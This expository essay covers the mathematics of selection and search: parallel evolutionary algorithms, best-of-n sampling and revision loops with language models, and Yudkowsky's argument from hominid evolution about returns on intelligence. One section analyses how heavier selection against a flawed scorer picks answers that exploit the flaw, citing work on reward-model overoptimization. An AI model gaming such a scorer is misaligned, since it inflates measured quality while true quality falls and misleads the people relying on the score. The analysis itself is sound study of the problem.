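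The limit does not apply to searches that use the scores themselves, or to gradient-based methods, which measure the slope in every direction. On a perfect sphere where the score is the squared distance to the optimum, d + 1 exact scores are enough to calculate the optimum by solving linear equations. Algorithms that only compare candidates give up this information but gain robustness. Akimoto and colleagues explain that an algorithm that uses only the ranking behaves exactly the same whether it is given the scores, their cubes or their logarithms.

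### Parallel search on a string of bits

Theorists have calculated how much parallel evaluation helps most precisely for a toy problem called OneMax, in which the candidates are strings of L zeros and ones and the score is the number of ones. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes the (1+λ) algorithm, which keeps one string. In each round, the algorithm makes λ copies of the string, flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/L, and replaces the current string with the best copy unless that copy is worse.

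With one copy per round, the last few bits take the most time. If k of the L bits are still wrong, the probability that a copy corrects one of them and leaves every other bit unchanged is about k/(eL), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the waiting times gives roughly eL ln L evaluations, or about 19,000 for 1,000 bits.

Extra copies help most near the end. When only one of 1,000 bits is wrong, about one copy in 2,700 corrects it without damaging another bit, so making 100 copies per round shortens the wait almost a hundredfold. At the beginning, half the bits are wrong and more than a quarter of all copies are improvements. Making 100 copies per round then raises the score by about 2.7 bits per round, only eight times the 0.34 bits gained with a single copy.

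*A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ+λ) EA* (2018) analyses this early phase, in which a large round can gain several points at once. The chance that a copy corrects k bits falls roughly as 1/k!, faster than exponentially, so the best of λ copies gains about ln λ/ln ln λ bits. This gain grows even more slowly than ln λ.

The total number of rounds reflects both phases. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) gives it, up to constant factors, as

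(L ln L)/λ + (L ln ln λ)/ln λ.

The first term comes from the final bits and shrinks in proportion to λ. The second comes from the early phase and hardly shrinks. The speed-up stops being linear when the two are about equal, at a λ of the order of

ln L × ln ln L / ln ln ln L.

Without the unknown constant, this is about 20 for a string of 1,000 bits and 38 for a string of a million. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) calls such a value the cut-off point. Up to the cut-off point, parallel evaluation saves time without increasing the total number of evaluations by more than a constant factor. Well beyond it, the search still finishes sooner but needs more total evaluations.

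When λ is large, flipping more bits per copy helps, because a bigger round can include riskier candidates. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) cites a lower bound on the number of rounds, of order L/ln λ + (L ln L)/λ, for versions that adjust this rate as they go. The first term matches the information argument, since the search has to determine L bits and gains at most log₂ λ bits of information per round.

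OneMax has a low cut-off because improvements are easy to find for most of the search. If only one candidate in a million were an improvement at every stage, 1,000 parallel candidates would make the search almost 1,000 times as fast. Similarly, small asexual populations spend most of their time waiting for a beneficial mutation, while in large ones many beneficial mutations compete.

### Language models as a source of candidates

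In the searches above, new candidates are random variations. A language model can propose candidates, such as proofs or pieces of code, that are much better than random ones. Because it chooses its words partly at random, it gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The simplest search, best-of-n sampling, scores n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The amount of selection in this procedure can be calculated without knowing anything about the answers. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, and let u be the share that an answer beats. For a single answer, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density nu^(n−1). The divergence of the second distribution from the first, in natural units, is

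∫ nu^(n−1) ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is the same measure as genetic information, with best-of-n in place of natural selection. Dividing by ln 2 gives 2.0 bits for ten samples, 5.2 for 100 and 8.5 for 1,000. Reaching 20 bits would take nearly three million samples. The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. The divergence is smaller when there are ties, and zero if the model always gives the same answer.

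The improvement in quality from those bits depends on the upper tail of the score distribution, as it does for any best of N draws. If the scores are normally distributed, going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises the expected best score by 0.7 standard deviations. A model whose average score was higher by that amount, with the same spread, would reach the same expected best with 100 samples instead of 1,000.

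Some answers are simply right or wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a problem independently has a probability p of succeeding, then with p = 1% the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts. With p = 0.01%, it is 1% after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000. Coverage is the share of a set of problems for which at least one attempt succeeds. A problem typically gets solved once the number of attempts exceeds 1/p, so the shape of the coverage curve depends on how p varies between problems. If 15% of the problems have a p between 1% and 10%, another 15% between 0.1% and 1%, and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 15 percentage points. Coverage then rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, although the chance of failing on any one problem falls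 exponentially.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a set of real software bugs, coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose for one of the models they tested from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That is an average of 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts. Later models solve far more on the first attempt, but the study still shows clearly what repetition alone can do. Benefiting from higher coverage also requires identifying a correct answer among the attempts, which automatic tests can do when the task is to write code. Where no such tests existed, the researchers tried majority votes and models trained to score answers, and both stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

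### Revising the best answer

Best-of-n uses all its evaluations in one round. An alternative is to show the model its best answer so far and ask for improvements. Whether this works better depends on how good the revisions are.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 samples scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The same budget can instead be split into ten rounds of ten, with each round after the first revising the best answer so far. If revisions are on average as good as the answer they revise and vary as much as the original answers, the total gain averages 15.4 standard deviations. The gain falls to 6.8 if revisions are on average one standard deviation worse than the answer they revise, and to 2.3 if they are two standard deviations worse, which is slightly less than the gain from a single round of 100.

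The advantage of rounds therefore comes from how the proposer uses a good starting point. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* argues more generally that a search might as well be random if the tested candidates carry no information about the untested ones.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies this method to computer programs. It keeps a database of programs with their scores and puts some of the better ones into a prompt for a language model, which generates changes. It then runs the changed programs and adds the results to the database. Because a prompt can contain several earlier programs, the model can combine ideas from them, which is a form of recombination. AlphaEvolve uses a smaller, faster model to generate many of the suggestions and a larger model for fewer but better ones.

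In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts, plotting results against the computing budget. They used two mathematical tasks, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging spheres so that as many as possible touch a central one. One version gave the model the same initial program every time, which removes the benefit of successive rounds. Another used only a small language model, which lowers the quality of the proposals. Both did worse than the full system, so the results depended on both good proposals and repeated selection. Two tasks are too few to show how much each contributes in general, and both have scores that a computer can check exactly.

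Choosing better candidates can also greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their system needed only about 150 program evaluations to find a record solution for packing circles into a square. The system rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier programs without testing them, balances building on the best programs against exploring less-used ones, and learns which of several language models produces the most useful proposals. In population terms, rejecting near-copies increases neighbourhood variance without adding evaluations.

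### When the scorer is wrong

All these searches improve the score, which may differ from the quality someone wants. The least harmful scoring error is random noise unrelated to the candidates. If true quality and scoring errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than the mean, instead of 2.5 without errors. The winner's score is partly luck and tends to overstate its quality, but a larger sample still finds better candidates on average.

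Noise is more dangerous in a search that always moves to the apparent winner, because every step has a sideways cost. Arnold gives the normalized progress on a noisy sphere as

σ*c/√(1 + ϑ²) − σ*²/2,

where ϑ is the strength of the noise divided by σ*. With ten candidates and noise of strength 2, the best possible progress falls from 1.18 to 0.26. Once the noise exceeds 2c, or 3.1 here, the search moves away from the optimum on average, whatever its step size. More candidates raise this threshold, though only to 5.0 for 100. Averaging the best μ raises it to 2μc, which for the best 27 of 100 is about 66 if the number of dimensions is very large.

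Longer test steps also help, because they increase the true differences between candidates relative to the noise. The search can then take a shorter step in the chosen direction. With an exact scorer, short test steps and long moves work better, so the best way to use a large round of evaluations depends on how reliable the scores are.

Systematic errors can make additional search harmful even when noise would not. Suppose a scorer ranks answers perfectly, except that a flaw gives the top score to one in 10,000 answers that is only of average quality. The search picks such an answer about 1% of the time with 100 samples and about 63% of the time with 10,000.

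| Samples | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Expected true quality, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

The best sample size here is around 1,000. At that size, the next sample is about ten times as likely to be a better answer as to exploit the flaw, but a better answer gains only about 0.3 standard deviations, while exploiting the flaw loses more than three. With larger samples, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, although the measured score keeps rising.

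Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a curve of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained small models to imitate the scores of a larger one, which served as the true standard, and then used the imitations to select answers by best-of-n. If x is the square root of the divergence ln n − (n − 1)/n, the true score followed approximately

x(α − βx),

with constants α and β that depended on the scorer. It rises at first, peaks at x = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger scoring models allowed more selection before the decline.

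One error can do more damage in a search with many rounds, because a flawed candidate that wins becomes the starting point for the next round, and selection then refines the flaw. Occasionally checking the winners with a second, independent scorer not used for selection can reveal this problem. If the first score keeps rising while the second falls, more evaluations no longer help.

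## What human evolution says about returns on cumulative selection

Someone who breeds flies or runs a search algorithm knows how much selection was applied and can measure the result. For the human mind, researchers have to infer both from fossils and genomes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that this record is hard to reconcile with steeply diminishing returns on selection for intelligence.

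He starts with the pace of change in hominids, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Australopithecus*, an ape that walked upright, appeared about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and modern humans appeared 1.8 million years after that. Brain size, tools and campfires suggest that progress was steady or accelerated somewhat. If improvements had become much harder to find, the second interval should have been far longer.

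Selection on brains probably intensified too, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. Faster progress may therefore only reflect more selection, with total improvement rising in proportion to it. But Yudkowsky thinks returns cannot have fallen far below proportional, because mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread to the whole population. If improvements had become very small, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

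### What brain size can measure

Whether brain growth sped up depends on whether it is measured in cubic centimetres or percentages. Using round figures of 450, 900 and 1,350 cubic centimetres for the brains at the three stages, growth rose from about 140 to 250 cubic centimetres per million years. In percentage terms it hardly changed, at about 24% and 25% per million years. Nobody knows which measure, if either, tracks the ability to think.

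Both figures are also rates per million years, but the argument is about returns per unit of selection. If selection on brains was ten times as strong in the later period, brain growth in cubic centimetres per unit of selection fell by more than 80%, even though growth per million years rose. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much selection increased, so the fossils are compatible with linear returns but can't establish them.

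He also warns that brain size is a weak guide to intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brain works. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if size had been enough, humans would have evolved much faster. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that correlation.

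Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained useful.

This is a better argument than the growth curve because it doesn't need a scale for intelligence. However, a richer diet could also have supplied the energy for larger brains. The argument also shows only that returns stayed worthwhile, not how large they were. Yudkowsky himself finds it plausible that returns have levelled off in very recent history, because human heads seem to be smaller than birth allows, yet there has apparently been no strong recent selection for bigger brains.

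### Serial depth

Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with a bigger prefrontal cortex, though one might expect a largely new organ if selection on brains intensified greatly. Yudkowsky explains this by serial depth, the number of improvements that must come in sequence because each depends on the one before.

Suppose mutation B helps only individuals who also carry mutation A. While 1% of a sexual population carries A, mating keeps putting B into genomes that lack A, so B's average advantage is about a hundredth of its full value. Selection favors B only weakly until A is common. If mutation C needs both A and B, selection favors C only weakly until B is common too. Mutations that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time.

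A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 460 generations to spread from one copy to half of a population of a million. Ten such mutations spreading one after another therefore take about 4,600 generations, even if each one is available as soon as it becomes useful. Stronger selection on each mutation reduces this time, but selection on more genes at once does not.

Perhaps 250,000 generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If each improvement in a chain takes 460 generations, there was time for more than 500 successive improvements, or about 50 if each has an advantage of only 0.3%. How much redesign 50 or 500 improvements would allow is hard to say, but the limit on successive improvements makes the resemblance between human and chimpanzee brains less surprising. It also weakens the case for linear returns. If complex designs require one improvement after another,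 spreading twice as much selection over more genes does not produce twice as much complex design.

### Fitness benefits and cognitive benefits

How fast a mutation for better thinking spreads depends on how much it improves thinking ability, multiplied by how much that improvement raises fitness. Suppose early mutations each add one point of thinking ability, and each point raises fitness by 1%. If later mutations add only a tenth of a point, but each point now raises fitness by 10%, they spread just as fast, so the tenfold fall in ability gained per mutation can't be detected from the rate of fixation.

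Yudkowsky makes an exception of this kind for sexual selection. If everybody tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter, small differences in intelligence bring disproportionate rewards, and he says we should reduce our estimate of the returns in that case. But the exception also applies outside mating, because competition for allies or status could have the same effect. And a rising reward for intelligence is one of the main ways selection on brains could have intensified.

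The fixation rule also allows mutations with very small benefits to fix. The 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus* are about 72,000 generations of 25 years, enough time for a mutation with a 0.03% advantage to spread from a single copy to fixation in a population with an effective size of 10,000. That advantage is a hundredth of the 3% in Yudkowsky's usual example. His argument is stronger as a claim about speed, because when mutations fix one at a time, the speed of evolution is proportional to the square of the benefit. A hundredfold drop in benefit would therefore make evolution 10,000 times slower, unless useful mutations became much more common.

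Traits governed by many genes can change without any variant reaching fixation. Suppose 10,000 genes affect intelligence equally, and the better variant of each has a frequency of 50%. Raising each frequency to 51% increases average intelligence by 2.8 genetic standard deviations. If one standard deviation raises fitness by 1%, selection takes about 280 generations to produce this change. Each variant has an advantage of only about 0.014%, and a new mutation with an advantage that small would almost certainly disappear.

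Intelligence could therefore rise quickly for a while even if new mutations had become almost useless. But over millions of years, mutation has to replace the variation that selection and drift remove. If the effect of every new mutation fell tenfold, the variance that mutation adds would fall a hundredfold, and in Hill's formula the long-term response would fall with it. So the hominid record probably rules out a collapse in the supply of improvements, but a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

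### One lineage and its observers

In the 2008 debate, Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that he could hardly have much confidence in his abstractions without connecting them to the historical record or to other data. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the doubling time of a future growth curve requires a close fit to the data, but ruling out whole classes of curves may not.

That is a fair defence of asking only whether returns fell steeply. But three stages in one lineage give only two growth rates to compare, and we have no measurement of selection for either.

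Yudkowsky argues that if returns diminished steeply, chimpanzees should have nearly caught up while hominids struggled with the harder steps. This is what happened with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) offers a different explanation for why humans have no equals. Humans drove many species extinct, including, in the paper's account, all other hominids, and took over the niche of dominant tool-user. The first species to fill that niche may prevent others from following, even if the evolutionary steps are easy.

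We also may not be able to infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily, because observers exist only where it evolved. Even if it evolved on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wonders about this would live on a planet where it did.

How much we can learn from human evolution depends on a dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all observers of some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Our existence is then no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom find that this addition favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, so strongly that it can outweigh almost any biological evidence. Some people will regard that as a reason to reject the Self-Indication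 Assumption.

Luck can also distort the timing of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom use Hanson's example of five locks that take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick on average. If we hear only from people who opened all five within an hour, we will find that they spent about equally long on each of the three hardest locks. Steps in the history of life that took similar amounts of time may therefore have differed enormously in difficulty.

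This is less of a problem for hominids. Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that evolution needed few such improbable steps. If it had needed seven, only 21% of Earth-like planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. If the last of the seven completed human intelligence and the other six happened at random times over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of those six happened in the past six million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step has probably occurred since the split from chimpanzees. A series of improbable steps is therefore a poor explanation for the growth of hominid brains.

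Other animals provide evidence about earlier stages in the evolution of intelligence. Octopuses evolved tool use and a good memory independently of us, since our last common ancestor with them was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Getting from primitive nervous systems to animals like these was therefore probably not extremely hard, although their brains may not be of a kind that evolution could extend to human-level intelligence.

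### How much selection was there?

Genomes contain some direct evidence of recent selection. A variant that has spread quickly sits in a long stretch of DNA that its carriers share, because crossovers have had little time to break it up. Hawks and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, used such stretches to estimate the ages of selected variants, with data on 3.9 million variable positions in human DNA. They found far more young variants than a constant rate of adaptation would produce. If adaptation had always happened at the recent rate, people today would have at most a tenth of their observed genetic diversity, and nearly 100 times as many of these stretches would have reached high frequency.

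*Accelerated Human Evolution* (2011), a biology teacher's blog post, quotes the paper's conclusion that the recent rate of human evolution must be one or two orders of magnitude above the long-term rate. The often-repeated hundredfold figure is the top of that range, and Mattmiller (2007) applied it to the past 5,000 years in a university press release.

Hawks and colleagues linked the acceleration to population growth, since more people produce more new mutations. If they are right, the acceleration came from greater resources and is not evidence of better returns on them. The acceleration also has limited relevance to the hominid argument. A hundredfold rate for 5,000 years produces as much adaptation as 500,000 years at the old rate, and nearly all the growth in brain size came before the acceleration. Yudkowsky points out that many of the changes may involve digesting milk and wheat,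 or skin colour.

Critics doubted that selection had accelerated. Econlib (2007) quotes a blogger, p-ter, who asked whether the test could detect old and recent sweeps equally well. If it misses most of the old ones, selection will seem to have accelerated even if it did not. *why simulations are important* (2007), a post on a population-genetics blog, criticized Hawks and colleagues for not running the simulations needed to settle this. Without them, according to the post, there might be 300 strong sweeps in progress or 2,000. *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome* (Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues, 2007) used a different method on 1.2 million positions and found very strong evidence for 101 recent sweeps near known genes.

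A later study, *Classic Selective Sweeps Were Rare in Recent Human Evolution* (2011), looked for traces of completed sweeps and found no difference between human genomes and simulations without selection. Its test should have detected a difference if such sweeps had caused more than 10% of the genetic changes specific to humans.

Collins (2012), in *Selective sweeps in humans*, quotes Hawks's view that complete sweeps are few, while partial sweeps are abundant and nearly all very recent. This is plausible because even a variant with a 3% advantage needs about 23,000 years to take over a population of a million, so a very recent sweep would probably still be incomplete.

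Ancient DNA lets researchers follow genetic variants through time instead of inferring their history from living people. Akbari, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*, searched for consistent trends in 8,433 people who lived in West Eurasia (Europe and parts of the Middle East) over the past 14,000 years. The published version, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), nearly doubled the sample. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* reports 10,016 newly sequenced ancient people, 5,820 from earlier work and 6,438 modern people.

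Earlier ancient-DNA studies had found only about 21 cases of directional selection, according to Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought*. The Brighter Side's *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds* gives the new total as 479 variants. This increase reflects better detection, so it does not itself show that selection became stronger. Akbari and colleagues separately found that selection accelerated after the transition to farming, which supports the direction of Hawks's claim, though not necessarily its size, and only for one region. Selection accounted for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency, while migration, mixing and drift caused most of the rest.

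*Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that combinations of variants that predict cognitive test performance in living people became more common over the past 10,000 years. This kind of change involves slight shifts in many genes, without fixation. The result doesn't show that people became better at thinking, or that selection favoured thinking. Technology Networks notes that some modern traits in the study, such as household income, have no prehistoric equivalent, and that the analysis cannot identify what made a variant useful when it first arose.

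### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky uses the hominid record to predict how hard it will be to improve artificial intelligence. Natural selection requires every intermediate stage to be useful, which helps explain why freely rotating wheels are rare in living things. Engineers can plan a whole wheel at once, so he expects improvements to be no harder for them than for evolution. If improvement did not become much harder for evolution after *Homo erectus*, engineers who could build an equivalent of *Homo erectus* should reach human level fairly soon afterwards. He would be astonished if building that equivalent took 80 years and reaching human level took another 90.

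This requires that returns didn't fall steeply in hominids and that the difficulty of engineering follows a similar curve. Engineering could be much easier than evolution up to *Homo erectus* and only slightly easier after that, in which case engineers might take equally long on both stretches. Yudkowsky considers this possible but improbable, because nothing specific points to such an irregularity and because humans share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees. Fossils and genomes can provide evidence of that shared architecture, but not of which parts of a brain are hard for an engineer to build.

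Engineers could not simply repeat the process either. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, so a search aimed at intelligence could need far less computation. They could not say whether this would reduce the requirement by five orders of magnitude or 25.
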